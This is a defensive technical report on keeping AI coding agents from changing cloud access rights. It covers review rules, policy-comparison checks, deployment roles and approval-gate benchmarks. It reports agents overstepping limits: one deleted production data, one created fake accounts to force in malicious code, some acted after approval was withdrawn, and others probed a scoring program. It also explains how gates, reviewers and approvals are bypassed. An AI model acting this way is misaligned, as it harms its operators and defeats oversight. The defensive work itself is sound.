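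An earlier experiment more closely resembles an engineer giving an agent a short instruction. In *Synthesizing Access Control Policies using Large Language Models*, Vatsa, Patel and Eiers (2025) had GPT-4 write 47 policies from loose descriptions. Most did not match the intended policy, and inspection showed that they were too broad because the descriptions were imprecise. With a structured format that spelled out each permission, most of the policies were more precise. GPT-4 is now an old model, but a better one still has to guess what a vague request was meant to exclude.

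Security scans of AI-written infrastructure code find high failure rates, which are easy to misapply to access rights. *Security-First Evaluation of Text-to-Terraform* (Vargas, Mansilha and Kreutz, 2026) had seven models write Terraform for 17 AWS tasks and checked the code with Checkov, which tests infrastructure code against security rules. Even with detailed security instructions, the best model's valid code passed every rule only 23.1% of the time. *Deployability-Centric Infrastructure-as-Code Generation* (2025) tested six older models on 153 tasks for a different tool and found an average pass rate of 8.4%.

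But the tasks that Vargas and colleagues chose covered storage, encryption keys and networks, not IAM. Two of the most common failures were missing notifications about storage events and missing copies in another region, neither of which gives anybody access. A file also fails if it breaks a single rule. The templates in the 2025 study met 75.3% of the rules on average, although few met all of them.

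*TerraProbe* (Alsaid, Nebolisa and Abbas, 2026) reports nine cases in which a model's repair satisfied Checkov but left a wildcard access grant in place. It describes the Checkov rule involved as a rule about access policies, but Vargas and colleagues list the same rule as one about network logs. The nine cases are weak evidence until someone resolves that discrepancy.

Vargas and colleagues cite earlier studies in which infrastructure code written by people also often broke security rules. *Permissions on the Loose* (2026) uses a program that analyses the source code of real applications on services like Lambda to measure how far their access policies exceed what the code needs. The same method could show whether agents grant more unneeded rights than the developers they work for. Agents produce far more infrastructure code than they used to. The number of agent pull requests in Barrak and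 colleagues' data rose from fewer than 100 a month before May 2025 to 8,057 in May 2026. If the estimated rates held that month, roughly a thousand of those pull requests broadened permissions.

### A deleted website, but no reported access change

A brief search of news coverage found no incident in which an agent's infrastructure code changed anyone's access rights. This is only weak evidence that it has not happened, because granting excessive access usually breaks nothing. A company may not notice the mistake, and has little reason to publicise it if it does.

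The closest case involved deleted resources. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Code deletes developers' production setup, including its database and snapshots* describes how Alexey Grigorev used Claude Code to move a website to AWS, where it would share infrastructure with another of his sites. He forgot to provide Terraform's state file, which records existing resources, so Terraform created duplicates. Grigorev asked the agent to clean up the duplicates and then supplied the missing file, which also described the other site. The agent ran Terraform's "destroy" operation and deleted both sites, including a database with 2.5 years of records and its snapshots. Amazon support helped restore the data within about a day.

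The agent ran Terraform directly, with no separate approval before the deletion. Grigorev has since stopped it from running Terraform commands. He now reviews every plan and runs any destructive action himself, which again separates proposing a change from applying it.

The case also shows that the same Terraform command can have very different effects with a different state file, even if the configuration files are unchanged. An agent that can replace the state file therefore has power over everything listed in it. If the shop's state file included the `google_project_iam_policy` resource for its servers, a similar "destroy" would also remove the access of every engineer without an organisation-level role.

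## Review and automated checks on infrastructure changes

An agent's edit to infrastructure code changes access only if it passes the pipeline's checks and the deployment role has permission to apply it. GitHub can require a second person to approve the edit first, and AWS can check whether an edited policy allows anything new. Both controls help, but barring the ordinary deployment role from changing access at all is more reliable.

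### GitHub's rules for its own coding agent

GitHub's coding agent, Copilot cloud agent, takes a task from a user, writes the code and opens a pull request. GitHub places tighter limits on it than on a human colleague. The agent can push edits to only one branch, a working copy of the files kept apart from the main version. It cannot approve or merge a pull request, or mark its own as ready for review, so a person has to merge its work.

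GitHub's *Review output from Copilot* says that if a repository requires approvals, the approval of the person who requested the agent's work doesn't count towards the required number, so somebody else has to approve it. When the agent runs on a schedule, the same restriction applies to whoever set up the schedule. This rule would prevent the arrangement Amazon described for Kiro, in which the engineer running the agent was also the only person to authorise its actions. Where a repository doesn't require approvals, however, the engineer who asked for a change can apparently merge it alone.

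By default, GitHub's automated pipelines, called Actions workflows, do not run on code from the Copilot coding agent until a person with write access to the repository approves them. GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026) explains that workflows may have access to tokens and secrets. The approval requirement therefore protects against the danger of running a Terraform plan on unreviewed code. Since March 2026, repository administrators have been able to turn off the requirement to get test results sooner, but GitHub warns that unreviewed code could then gain write access to the repository or read its secrets.

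Even with the default setting, running the code requires fewer approvals than merging it. The requester can approve the run, because only people with write access can start the agent. A repository with Terraform files should keep the default and also give workflows a read-only role until the code is merged.

Administrators can also let an AI reviewer supply the required approval. Copilot code review is a separate tool that comments on pull requests. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) announced in September that the tool's approval can count like a colleague's. The feature is in preview and off by default, and administrators can limit it to certain files. GitHub cancels the approval if somebody adds edits after Copilot has approved.

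Neither the announcement nor the documentation specifies whether Copilot may approve a pull request that Copilot cloud agent wrote. Such an approval would add little, because Copilot code review already checks the agent's work before the agent finishes. GitHub also says the reviewer takes its instructions from the branch under review, so an agent that writes to that branch could change what its reviewer checks. An organisation that turns the feature on should exclude every file that affects access.

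All these rules apply to GitHub's own agent. A coding agent on an engineer's laptop usually works under the engineer's account. GitHub does not let people approve their own pull requests, so the agent's work would still need approval from another account. But the agent could use the engineer's account to approve a pull request opened by a colleague or a colleague's agent.

### Protected branches and required owners

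A protected branch accepts only changes that meet conditions an administrator sets. The shop could require every change to the main branch to arrive as a pull request that has one approval and passes certain automated checks. GitHub applies these conditions to its agent too.

One approval from any colleague is a weak safeguard for access rights, because the colleague may know little about them. GitHub therefore lets a repository name owners for particular files, in a list called `CODEOWNERS`. The shop's list could be:

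```
/access/      @shop/access-owners
/.github/     @shop/access-owners
/AGENTS.md    @shop/access-owners
```

The first line covers a folder of roles and policies. The second covers the workflow files, the instructions for Copilot's reviews and the list of owners itself. The third covers a file of general guidance for coding agents, which Copilot's reviewer also reads. By itself, the list only triggers a review request to the owners, so an administrator also has to make their approval a condition of merging.

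GitHub takes the list of required reviewers from the branch that the change will be merged into, so a pull request cannot remove its own reviewers. The reviewer group needs at least two people, because a reviewer who asks the agent for a change cannot give the required approval.

GitHub counts approvals by account, and a program can create accounts. In October, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that a model called Mythos 5 had submitted malicious code to a software project during a test and made fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it (AISI, *Incident Report*, 2026). The maintainer refused, but the attempt shows that two accounts may not belong to two different people. The shop should check each owner against its staff records and keep agents from adding members to the owners' group.

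The agent must also be unable to change the branch rules. According to GitHub, administrators create these rules in the settings of a repository or of the whole organisation. Setting them for the organisation is safer, because an agent working in a repository administrator's session could change that repository's own rules. Some companies also manage their GitHub settings with Terraform, which puts the rules in a file. The agent should not be able to edit that file, and its account should not be on the list of accounts allowed to bypass the rules.

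Required-owner rules protect named files, but Terraform accepts an access policy in any file. If the basket application's policy is in the same file as its servers, the agent's wildcard edit won't go to the access owners for review. Moving existing policies into the `access` folder helps, but an agent can still write a new one elsewhere. A check therefore has to examine what each change does, whichever file it is in.

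### How well people review agents' code

The evidence from 2025 and 2026 on how well people review agents' access changes is indirect. Barrak and colleagues found merge rates that suggest reviewers treat access changes from agents and people alike, but those rates don't measure how well reviewers judge either. The policy-reading test by Vatsa and colleagues suggests that reviewers can miss a broad grant of access even when they have little else to read.

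Reviewers of agents' work have much more to read. AWS says a single agent can open dozens of pull requests in an afternoon. Barrak and colleagues report two median lengths for agents' pull requests, and two dozen at the lower median would total nearly 6,000 lines. A reviewer with that much code to read has strong reasons to skim.

None of this shows what share of unintended access changes reviewers catch, which is the figure that matters most to a defender. Until someone measures it, it is safer to treat review as a useful filter with an unknown failure rate. A program that calculates the effect of each policy change can at least direct reviewers to the lines that need attention.

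### How automated reasoning compares two policies

AWS's IAM Access Analyzer examines access policies. One of its checks, described in *CheckNoNewAccess*, compares an updated policy with the existing one and returns PASS if the update allows no new access and FAIL if it might. Two related checks, described in *Validate policies with IAM Access Analyzer custom policy checks*, test whether a policy grants any permission on a forbidden list and whether it makes a resource public.

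Simpler tools look for suspicious text, such as a wildcard. Backes, Bolignano and colleagues, in *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT*, point out that this is unreliable because it does not fully account for what the statements mean together. Trying every possible request is no better, since there are far too many possible file names. Automated reasoning instead turns each policy into a formula that is true for exactly the requests the policy allows. For a policy P and a request q:

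P(q) = (some allow statement in P matches q) and not (some deny statement in P matches q)

The update allows something new if there is any request q for which

new(q) and not old(q)

is true. A program called an SMT solver looks for such a request. It combines logic with rules about text, numbers and dates, and it either finds a request or proves that none exists. AWS contrasts this with its policy simulator, which only tests the individual requests that a user thinks of.

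Comparing policies can be extremely hard in theory because of the wildcards. Backes and colleagues report that in practice Zelkova, the AWS tool they built for this, answers 99% of questions about real policies in less than 160 milliseconds. A pipeline can therefore run a comparison on every pull request.

### The basket application's policy, worked by hand

The agent changed one line of the basket application's policy so that the application could show pictures from a new bucket. Leaving out the prefix that AWS puts on every bucket name, the two versions are:

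- old(q): the action is `s3:GetObject`, and the resource begins with `shop-images/`.
- new(q): the action is `s3:GetObject`, and the resource begins with `shop-` and has a slash somewhere after that.

A newly allowed request has to satisfy the second line but not the first. Both lines require the same action, so the difference must be in the resource. The resource has to begin with `shop-`, contain a later slash and not begin with `shop-images/`. The file `shop-customer-exports/march.csv` meets all three conditions, so the result is FAIL.

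The same method shows whether the edit removed any access. A request that lost access would have a resource name that begins with `shop-images/` but does not match the new pattern. Every name that begins with `shop-images/` has a slash somewhere after `shop-`, so it matches the new pattern. The edit therefore only added access.

Suppose the agent had correctly listed the two picture buckets by name. The check would still return FAIL, because the new policy allows access to `shop-images-2026/hat.jpg` and the old one didn't. A comparison with the old policy fails every grant of new access, including the ones people want. AWS's result can point to the statement responsible, but a reviewer still has to decide whether the new access is acceptable.

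The shop can separate good grants from bad ones by comparing each new policy with a fixed limit on permissions instead of with the previous version. AWS's *Introducing IAM Access Analyzer custom policy checks* calls this limit a reference policy. It typically allows actions broadly in one statement and denies the dangerous ones in another. Suppose the shop's reference policy allows everything except access to `shop-customer-exports`.

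| Version of the basket policy | Compared with the old policy | Compared with the reference policy |
|---|---|---|
| Every bucket whose name begins with `shop-` | FAIL | FAIL |
| The two picture buckets, by name | FAIL | PASS |

A reference policy of this kind has the same weakness as Microsoft's list of blocked permissions. If the shop later creates a bucket called `shop-payroll` and nobody adds it to the denied list, a policy that grants access only to that bucket will pass the check. A reference policy that lists only the permissions applications may have would catch this, although the shop would have to update that list more often.

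In AWS's demonstration, the pipeline runs the checks whenever somebody opens a pull request and posts any failures as a comment. A comment doesn't prevent merging, although this pipeline checks again before it deploys. On GitHub, an organization can require the checks to pass before changes are merged into the protected branch. AWS keeps the reference policy in a storage bucket outside the repository. The agent must not be able to write to that bucket, because it could then expand the permissions that the checks allow it to grant.

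Backes and colleagues give an example that many readers would misjudge. One policy lets students read an exam and teaching assistants read the exam and its answers. Another explicitly denies students the answers but allows everyone to read everything else in the course folder. The second policy exposes the rest of the folder to the public, including any class roster stored there, even though its prohibition makes it look stricter. The comparison detects this as easily as it detects a stray wildcard.

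### What the comparison misses

AWS (2024) suggests that security teams use such checks to approve conforming policies automatically and review the rest more closely. Automatic approval would be unsafe for an agent's changes because a policy that allows nothing passes the check for new access. An agent could therefore remove every engineer's rights.

The remedy is to compare the old and new policies in both directions. The second comparison, as Vatsa and colleagues define it, finds the requests that the old policy allows and the new one does not. With AWS's check, the pipeline can submit the two policies in reverse order, and a FAIL then means the change may have removed access. For a policy that gives people their access rights, the organization should require either a PASS in both directions or an owner's decision.

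Passing both comparisons still doesn't prove that anyone's effective permissions stayed the same, because each comparison covers only one policy. Barnett, D'Antoni and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling the AWS Authorization Engine*, describe a bucket policy that allows a role to read the bucket, while the role's own policy explicitly denies it. AWS refuses the request. If an agent deletes that deny statement, the role's own policy allows no more than before, so by the formula the comparison passes, but the role can now read the bucket. An agent can also lock an engineer out by adding a deny to the engineer's policy, which can cancel a right granted by another policy without failing either comparison. A simple precaution is to send every added or deleted deny statement to a person for review.

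Barnett and colleagues built a tool that models how AWS combines policies of different types, and AWS uses it in several of its applications. They tested it against the real authorisation system, and the unusual cases they found led to corrections in AWS's public documentation. A tool like this could compare effective permissions before and after a change, as the exact rule requires. However, it would detect only policy changes, and several of the changes in this table don't alter a policy's text.

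| The agent's change | Check for new access | Check in reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Widens the basket policy with a wildcard | FAIL | PASS |
| Deletes the statement that gives an engineer access | PASS | FAIL |
| Deletes a deny that was overriding another policy | PASS | PASS |
| Replaces the list of people who hold a policy | No policy text to compare | No policy text to compare |
| Replaces the code of the checkout application | No policy text to compare | No policy text to compare |
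| Replaces the list of people who hold a Google Cloud role | Not an AWS policy | Not an AWS policy |

In the fifth change, the earlier checkout example, the agent gains a right through another service. A reference policy can prevent some such cases. The one in AWS's demonstration forbids new policies that let an application pass a sensitive role to a service. It does not prevent cases where the application already has the stronger role and the agent changes only the code.

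The person setting up the check also has to include each role's trust policy, which lists who may take on the role and is separate from the policy that lists the role's permissions. If the pipeline submits only the permissions policy, an agent could let its own application take on an administrator role without any check failing.

### Separate repositories and deployment roles

Human review and automated checks both depend on spotting a bad change among many good ones. Separating access rules from other infrastructure code removes most of that work, because the pipeline that deploys the other code then lacks permission to change access rules. An organisation would keep two repositories, each with its own deployment role.

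| | Infrastructure repository | Access repository |
|---|---|---|
| Describes | Servers, applications, storage | Roles, policies, groups, lists of who has access |
| The agent may | Edit files and open pull requests | Draft pull requests, or nothing |
| Required approval | Any second engineer | An access owner |
| Deployment role can | Change servers and applications, and assign existing application roles | Change access |
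| Deployment role cannot | Change access | Change its own rights or the emergency accounts |

If the agent adds a wildcard to a policy in the infrastructure repository, an engineer may miss it and approve the change. AWS will still reject the change at deployment because the deployment role does not have permission to modify policies.

An explicit deny, preferably in a service control policy, should stop the ordinary deployment role from changing access policies. The deny has to cover the storage and encryption actions that change policies on buckets and encryption keys, because those policies also grant access and AWS doesn't treat changes to them as IAM actions. The role still needs permission to assign roles to applications, but the shop should limit this to application roles that stay within the agent's ceiling. On Google Cloud and Azure, the equivalent is a deployment identity that cannot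 change role bindings or assignments.

The access repository's deployment role becomes one of the most powerful identities in the company. Only the access pipeline should be able to use it, and only for changes that an owner has approved and merged. An administrator should change the role's own rights by hand.

The separation does not solve the problem of the checkout application, because the ordinary pipeline still deploys new code. The shop can move such applications into a third repository that the agent cannot edit, or require an owner's approval for changes to their code.

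### Delay and divided ownership

A feature that needs new access now takes two pull requests in a fixed order, first to grant the access and then to use it. When the shop retires the application, it should remove the access last. If an access owner takes two days to respond, the feature is delayed by two days. If the team abandons the feature in the meantime, the grant may remain with nothing using it.

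Experience at Microsoft suggests that the delay depends heavily on who owns the policies. Malik and colleagues describe a network system that keeps its access policies in repository files with required reviewers. For the first three months, a central team managed all the policies, and the median change took 5.3 days. After the teams that ran each tool took over their own policies, the median fell to 0.8 days, and conflicts between policies fell from 8.2 to 1.4 a month. This compares one system before and after the change, and other improvements during those months may have contributed.

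An organisation can therefore separate access files from other code without sending every change to a central security team. Each product team can have its own access owners, as long as they are not the people who asked for the change. Malik and colleagues acknowledge that the design assumes every team knows enough about security to write correct policies. They partly compensate with platform-wide limits that no team can override. A shared reference policy could serve the same purpose for the shop.

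Splitting ownership of access policies and application code can also leave each reviewer with only part of the information. The access owner sees a request for access to a bucket but may not see the code that will use it, while the application's reviewer sees the code but not the policy. Each could reasonably assume that the other has checked whether the application needs access to the whole bucket. Linking the two pull requests is an easy precaution, and the access owner should read both.

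### Agents as authors of access changes

There is a stronger case for letting agents draft changes in the access repository than for barring them from it entirely, provided that a person decides on each change and the agent cannot merge it. When a deployment fails, the agent has the error message and can often identify exactly which permission is missing. An engineer who writes the policy later from memory may well ask for more than that. Because a draft specifies the exact change, the pipeline can also compare it with the current policies before anyone reads it.

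A complete ban may also be hard to enforce. Engineers who use agents for the rest of their code will probably use them for policies too and submit the result under their own names, so GitHub would record the engineer as the author. If GitHub's own agent is allowed to submit drafts, GitHub marks it as the author of each edit, names the person who asked for the work and links to a log of the session.

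The main objection is that an agent can draft access changes so easily that it may send the owners more than they can read carefully. The shop can limit how many drafts an agent has open and reject any that fail the comparison with the reference policy. The harder problem is that a tidy draft can look like a finished decision. The pull request could show the results of both comparisons first, then the people and programs affected, and the agent's explanation last, so that the owner decides independently.

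## An experiment in dividing an agent's duties

When a person approves an access change that an agent drafted, a program still has to make sure that the approved change is the one that runs. Jing, an independent researcher in China, built a system to do this for commands and files on a Windows computer, though not for cloud access policies. In September 2026, Jing published measurements of how much protection several of the system's parts provide.

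### Four roles and a single-use approval

The system divides each operation among four roles:

- The planner drafts an action.
- The policy gate, a program with 17 rules, allows the action, refuses it or asks a person. If the person doesn't answer in time, the gate refuses.
- The executor holds the privileges and runs only what the gate has approved, after checking the approval again.
- The auditor reads the log on a schedule and reports anything unresolved.

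The agent cannot write to the gate, its rules or the log. The gate does not use a language model, so the same action under the same rules gets the same result, whichever model proposed it.

An agent can submit an action as ordinary command text or as a typed request. A typed request specifies the operation, which must come from a fixed list, along with full file paths and arguments of set types. There are many ways to write a command that deletes a file, and a gate that reads commands has to recognise all of them. With a typed request, the gate can read the operation and the file directly.

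When the gate approves a file to be run, it records a digest, a short code calculated from the file's content. If the content changes, so does the digest. The gate and the executor both recalculate the digest before the file runs. The executor then marks the approval as used, so it cannot authorise anything else.

### The cases and the results

Jing wrote 313 test cases in five groups.

| Group | Cases | What it tests |
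|---|---|---|
| Normal work | 54 | Whether the agent can still do its job |
| Openly dangerous operations | 74 | Whether the system stops actions such as deleting protected files or changing privileges |
| Disguised dangerous operations | 122 | Whether the system recognises a harmful action written in an unusual form |
| Tampering with approvals | 31 | Whether changed content or a forged or reused approval gets through |
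| Broken components | 32 | Whether the system refuses to act when, for example, its policy file is missing |

The experiment tested eight variants of the system on these cases, ranging from direct execution with no controls to the full architecture inside an operating-system sandbox, which limits where programs can make changes. The main measure, effective attack success, is the share of 117 disguised operations that a variant permitted. It excludes five others that could not have run on any variant.

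| Variant | Disguised attacks permitted | Normal tasks refused |
|---|---|---|
| Direct execution | 115 of 117 (98.3%) | 0 of 54 |
| Simple gate that checks command text | 51 of 117 (43.6%) | 0 of 54 |
| Full architecture | 36 of 117 (30.8%) | 0 of 54 |
| Full architecture with a check of the exact bytes | 36 of 117 (30.8%) | 0 of 54 |
| The same, inside a sandbox | 9 of 117 (7.7%) | 6 of 54 (11.1%) |

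These figures assume that the agent approves its own request whenever the gate requires approval, which is a sensible worst case for an agent that works unattended. Some of the nine remaining attacks might have failed if a careful person had answered the requests, but the experiment did not measure how people answer.

The 7.7% also leaves out the openly dangerous operations. The final variant has a "false allow" rate of 23.0% on these, or 17 of those 74 cases. This is higher than the rate for disguised attacks, probably because the gate refers many of the open ones to a person and the scoring counts each referral as permission.

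### How much of the gain comes from the sandbox

The simple gate stopped 64 of the attacks that succeeded under direct execution, the rest of the architecture stopped another 15, and the sandbox stopped 27 of the remaining 36. The sandbox limits what a command can change, whoever approved it, much as an explicit deny limits a deployment role on AWS, but it does not divide duties. An organisation that copied the four roles but gave its executor unlimited rights would therefore have no reason to expect the 7.7% figure. Because Jing added the sandbox last, the results don't show how many attacks it would have stopped without the gate.

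The sandbox also caused all six refusals of normal work. The gate's rules allowed changes in some places where the sandbox did not, so the gate approved tasks that then failed. An organisation could have the same problem if its reviewers approve changes that the deployment role lacks permission to make. Matching the two limits should remove most such refusals without weakening either control.

The 7.7% comes from a model of how the sandbox behaves, so Jing also ran 94 of the attacks against the real sandbox. Of the 66 that could test it, five (7.6%) had some effect. The two rates nearly match, but the five attacks that succeeded were not the five the model had predicted. A comparison with the sandbox switched off is stronger evidence. Among 88 attacks that ran both ways, 45 succeeded only with the sandbox off and none succeeded only with it on.

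In one of the real runs, an attack deleted a file outside the permitted area because the sandbox restricted deletions less strictly than writes. Kubernetes has a similar gap because its rule on granting permissions does not apply when someone deletes a binding. Anyone testing a control meant to prevent human lockout should test deletions separately.

### Telling a model to ask first

An easier approach is to instruct the model. Jing told three models (Claude Opus 5, DeepSeek v4.1 Flash and GPT-6 Astra) to require explicit approval before any dangerous action, then had each decide on 150 of the cases five times. Of the 2,250 calls, 2,249 finished and 2,164 produced a readable decision. The models permitted 349 of 447 openly dangerous operations (78.1%) and 94.7% of the disguised ones. They were also inconsistent, with the five answers to a case agreeing only 48.7% to 71.3% of the time, depending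 on the model.

The 78.1% overstates how often the models ignored the instruction, because the scoring again counts a request for approval as permission, although the instruction told the models to make such requests. GPT-6 Astra, which scored 100% on dangerous operations, asked for approval in 32.7% of all its calls, or about 245. Only 150 of its calls concerned normal work, so at least 95 of those requests came in the other groups, where asking was often the right response. The 78.1% is a fair estimate of what could happen if only the agent answers the requests, but it is much less informative about a model whose requests go to a person.

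The comparison with the full system is more informative because both were scored the same way. By majority vote over five attempts, Claude Opus 5 permitted 53 of 59 disguised attacks, compared with 9 of 117 for the sandboxed system. The exact gap is uncertain because the samples differ, but that difference probably doesn't explain a gap this large.

Even an obedient model can break the rule if it does not know that an approval has ended. In *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) tested this with five models that made changes on local services. Their instructions permitted a change only while the approval and the conditions it depended on still held. During each task, the owner withdrew the approval or changed one of those conditions.

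| Model | Unauthorised changes without notice | Unauthorised changes with notice |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 |

Fable's totals are smaller because its provider declined to answer some requests. The three strongest models followed the rule almost perfectly when they received a notice of the change. Without a notice, they usually went ahead, sometimes even though rereading the current state would have revealed the problem. A service that checked the approval at the moment of each write prevented every unauthorised change. The design guaranteed this result because the service and the scoring applied the same rule, but it shows why the check belongs in the service.

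Agents sometimes kept working after outside enforcement blocked them. In a related test, GPT, Fable and Sonnet fixed software bugs and tried to publish the result to production after the owner had silently withdrawn approval. All 12 attempts succeeded through a service that did not check the approval, and none of 12 succeeded through one that did. In 11 of the 12 blocked cases, the agent then published to a staging environment, which its instructions named as a fallback and for which it had separate approval.

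### Swapped content and reused approvals

The benchmark exposed four defects in Jing's software that design review had missed. Two concern approval and would be dangerous in any system that manages access rights.

An early version calculated a digest of the request but not of the file it referred to. Anyone who could edit the file could replace its content after approval, and the request would still match the digest. In a live test of seven variations of this swap, two deleted a decoy file. After the executor began checking the file's exact bytes, none of the seven ran. In the benchmark, the check raised the number of approval-tampering cases the system blocked from 19 to 28 of 31 (61.3% to 90.3%).

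Another version left approvals valid after use and blocked only 77.8% of attempts to reuse one. The defect did not show in the totals because each reuse looked like an ordinary approved action in the log. Making approvals single-use raised the share of blocked attempts to 100%. The executor now records each use, since a separate reporting step could fail and leave the approval valid.

Another defect caused the log to lose 9.66% of its entries when two programs wrote to it at once, and 31.32% when eight did. A lock that allows one write at a time stopped the losses. An organisation that relies on such a log to find out who changed an access policy should test it with several programs writing at once.

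Commercial agents have had similar problems with approval. Santos-Grueiro collected 17 security advisories about since-fixed defects in the agent products Cursor, OpenClaw and Claude Code. In 12, the product did something that the approval had never covered. In the other five, the approval stayed valid after something it depended on changed, such as the content of an approved script. Thirteen of the 17 advisories concern OpenClaw, so the sample doesn't show how common such defects are across the industry.

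### An approved access change

Suppose the shop's `reports` application needs to read sales figures. The agent drafts a typed request, and an access owner approves it on Monday:

```json
{
  "operation": "grant_access",
  "role": "app/reports",
  "action": "s3:GetObject",
  "resource": "arn:aws:s3:::shop-sales/*"
}
```

The next table shows what an executor would do under three kinds of approval. The first identifies the request only by its number, the second adds a digest of the exact content, and the third includes both but can be used only once.

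| What happens after the approval | Request number only | With exact content | With exact content, used once |
|---|---|---|---|
| The executor runs the request unchanged | Applied | Applied | Applied |
| The agent changes the resource to `shop-*/*` before the request runs | Applied | Refused | Refused |
| An engineer removes the access on Wednesday, and the agent resubmits the request on Thursday | Applied | Applied | Refused |
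| The agent uses Monday's decision to get a new approval token on Thursday | Applied | Applied | Applied |
| The owner withdraws the approval before the request first runs | Applied | Applied | Applied |

In the second row, the agent makes the same wildcard mistake as in the basket application's policy, but after the approval. With a content check, the change becomes a new request instead of a self-grant.

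In the third row, the engineer may have removed the access because someone had put customer names in the sales bucket. When the reports fail, the agent resubmits a request that the owner had approved. The request's content hasn't changed, so its digest matches, and only the record of use stops the agent from reversing the engineer's decision. A team could easily overlook this risk because repeating a grant usually has no effect while the access is in place.

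The fourth row describes a weakness in some single-use approvals. If the system records which tokens it has accepted but not which decision they came from, a new token makes an old decision usable again. In *Beyond Single-Use Tokens*, Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents would create this situation by accident. Agents requested an equivalent action again in 4,036 (39.8%) of the 10,152 runs in which the outcome of an action was unclear. The rate was highest, at 58%, when the confirmation of a completed action was lost.

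The remedy is a lasting record of the decision, including who approved what and how many times the approved action may happen. Xu and colleagues built a system that carries these details in a signed document, but an ordinary server that kept the same record blocked repeated actions just as well. For an access change, the record should also survive any restart of the executor.

To handle the fifth row, the executor has to check that the approval is still valid when it makes the change. It should also check that the facts behind the approval still hold. For example, suppose an owner approves a complete list of who may stop the servers, and an administrator then adds Ben by hand. Applying the approved list would remove him. Santos-Grueiro's design prevents this by recording the version of the resource that the approver relied on. If the version has since changed, the service refuses to apply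 the change, and someone has to review it again.

### Progent and other measured systems

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) is a better-known system that checks an agent's actions outside the model. In the current version of the paper, a language model writes a list of permitted tool calls based on the user's task and proposes changes as the work proceeds. An ordinary program checks each call against the list. For each proposed change, an SMT solver (the kind of program that AWS uses to compare policies) checks whether the new list permits anything that the old one didn't. Changes that only remove permissions take effect automatically, and those that add any need approval.

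*Progent* cut attack success from 39.9% to 1.0% on AgentDojo, a test that uses hidden instructions to try to redirect an office assistant, and from 70.3% to 3.9% on another test set, ASB. Both results assume an approver who accepts every expansion, so they depend on the generated rules rather than careful review. Attack success on AgentDojo fell to zero when a person reviewed the initial list and each expansion. Only 6% of updates needed approval, which matters if people tire of approving requests.

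The main tests used GPT-4o, now an old model. Shi and colleagues also tested Claude Sonnet 4, which resisted most attacks even without *Progent*. Adding *Progent* reduced the success rate of attacks from 6.8% to 0.5%, so its effect does not seem to depend on a weak model.

The figures of 1.0% for *Progent* and 7.7% for Jing's system are not comparable, because the tests assume different threats. AgentDojo tests whether hidden text can mislead an otherwise well-behaved agent, whereas Jing assumes that the agent is already hostile and submits harmful actions. When Xu and colleagues tested *Progent* on 282 workflows of their own, it let through 11% of unauthorised first actions and 17% of actions whose details had changed after approval. It also let through every repeated action, because its rules limit which calls an agent may make but not how many times it may use one approval.

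*Progent* lets an organisation write fixed rules that the generated ones cannot override, which is its most useful feature for a ban on access changes. One such rule could forbid every tool call that changes access. But when *Progent* runs as a proxy between the agent and its tools, it cannot check tools built into the agent. An agent with its own shell and suitable credentials could bypass the proxy, much as it could bypass AWS's controls on MCP servers.

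### Testing the idea on cloud access

Jing designed the system, wrote the attacks and scored the results alone, on a single Windows computer. The cases include changes to local privileges but none to cloud roles, trust policies or group membership. Testing the shop's most dangerous case, in which an agent edits a file that a pipeline later turns into access, would have required running the pipeline too. The results support putting checks outside the model and limiting the executor's rights, but the rates do not carry over to cloud IAM.

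The study also excludes collusion between agents, which is where separation of duties among agents is most doubtful. The gate is a fixed program, so a planner cannot persuade it, but another agent might answer the gate's requests for approval. *L3M* (2026) describes a system that addresses part of this problem by design, in which an agent can grant rights to agents it creates but never to itself. In one arrangement, the agent that builds a program cannot run it. These rules stop either agent from doing harm alone but do not by themselves stop two agents that cooperate.

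Researchers have built several parts of what a direct test would need. Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools*, connected agents to 122 real tools, some of which manage cloud servers and databases. Nothing outside the model enforced limits, and attackers' instructions succeeded in 84.8% of cases on average. The attacks included disrupting infrastructure and destroying data, but the study has no category for access changes. He and Yu (2026), in *OpenKedge*, enforce limits outside the model by giving each approved action a short-lived identity that can do nothing else, but they tested this on simulated cloud changes. *InfraBench* (2026) runs agents on realistic infrastructure and audits their commands. It flagged 27 of 16,511 commands, including destructive shortcuts and attempts to probe the scoring program.

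A test of the ban itself should run in a disposable cloud organisation with real roles for the agent, the pipeline and several people. It should be scored by comparing everyone's effective permissions before and after each run. Checking the request is not enough because, as Zhu and Wang (2026) explain in *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents*, the same approved request can produce a cloud server with a narrow role or one with a much broader identity. Alsaid and colleagues likewise recommend comparing a policy's effect before and after an AI-written repair.

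A run passes if the exact rule still holds after pipelines and scheduled jobs have run. The check has to wait until then because an agent that had just added itself to the on-call list would pass an earlier one. Some tasks should need several steps, because, as *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out, permitted steps can add up to a forbidden result. Other tasks should legitimately need new access, so that the test also measures how often an agent asks for the right change and gets it.

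To separate the effect of dividing duties from the effect of limiting rights, the test needs four arrangements instead of a ladder:

| | Deployment role can change access | Deployment role cannot change access |
|---|---|---|
| No gate or approver | Neither control | Limit alone |
| Gate and human approver | Division of duties alone | Both controls |

The approvers should be real people who do not know which requests are harmful. Some runs should use two or more agents that share a model and could approve each other's work.

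The test would also need many trials. If an agent never breaks the rule in n independent trials, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 1% therefore takes about 300 failure-free trials in each arrangement, and showing 0.1% takes about 3,000. The trials also have to cover different ways in which access can change, so repeating one case 300 times would not be enough.
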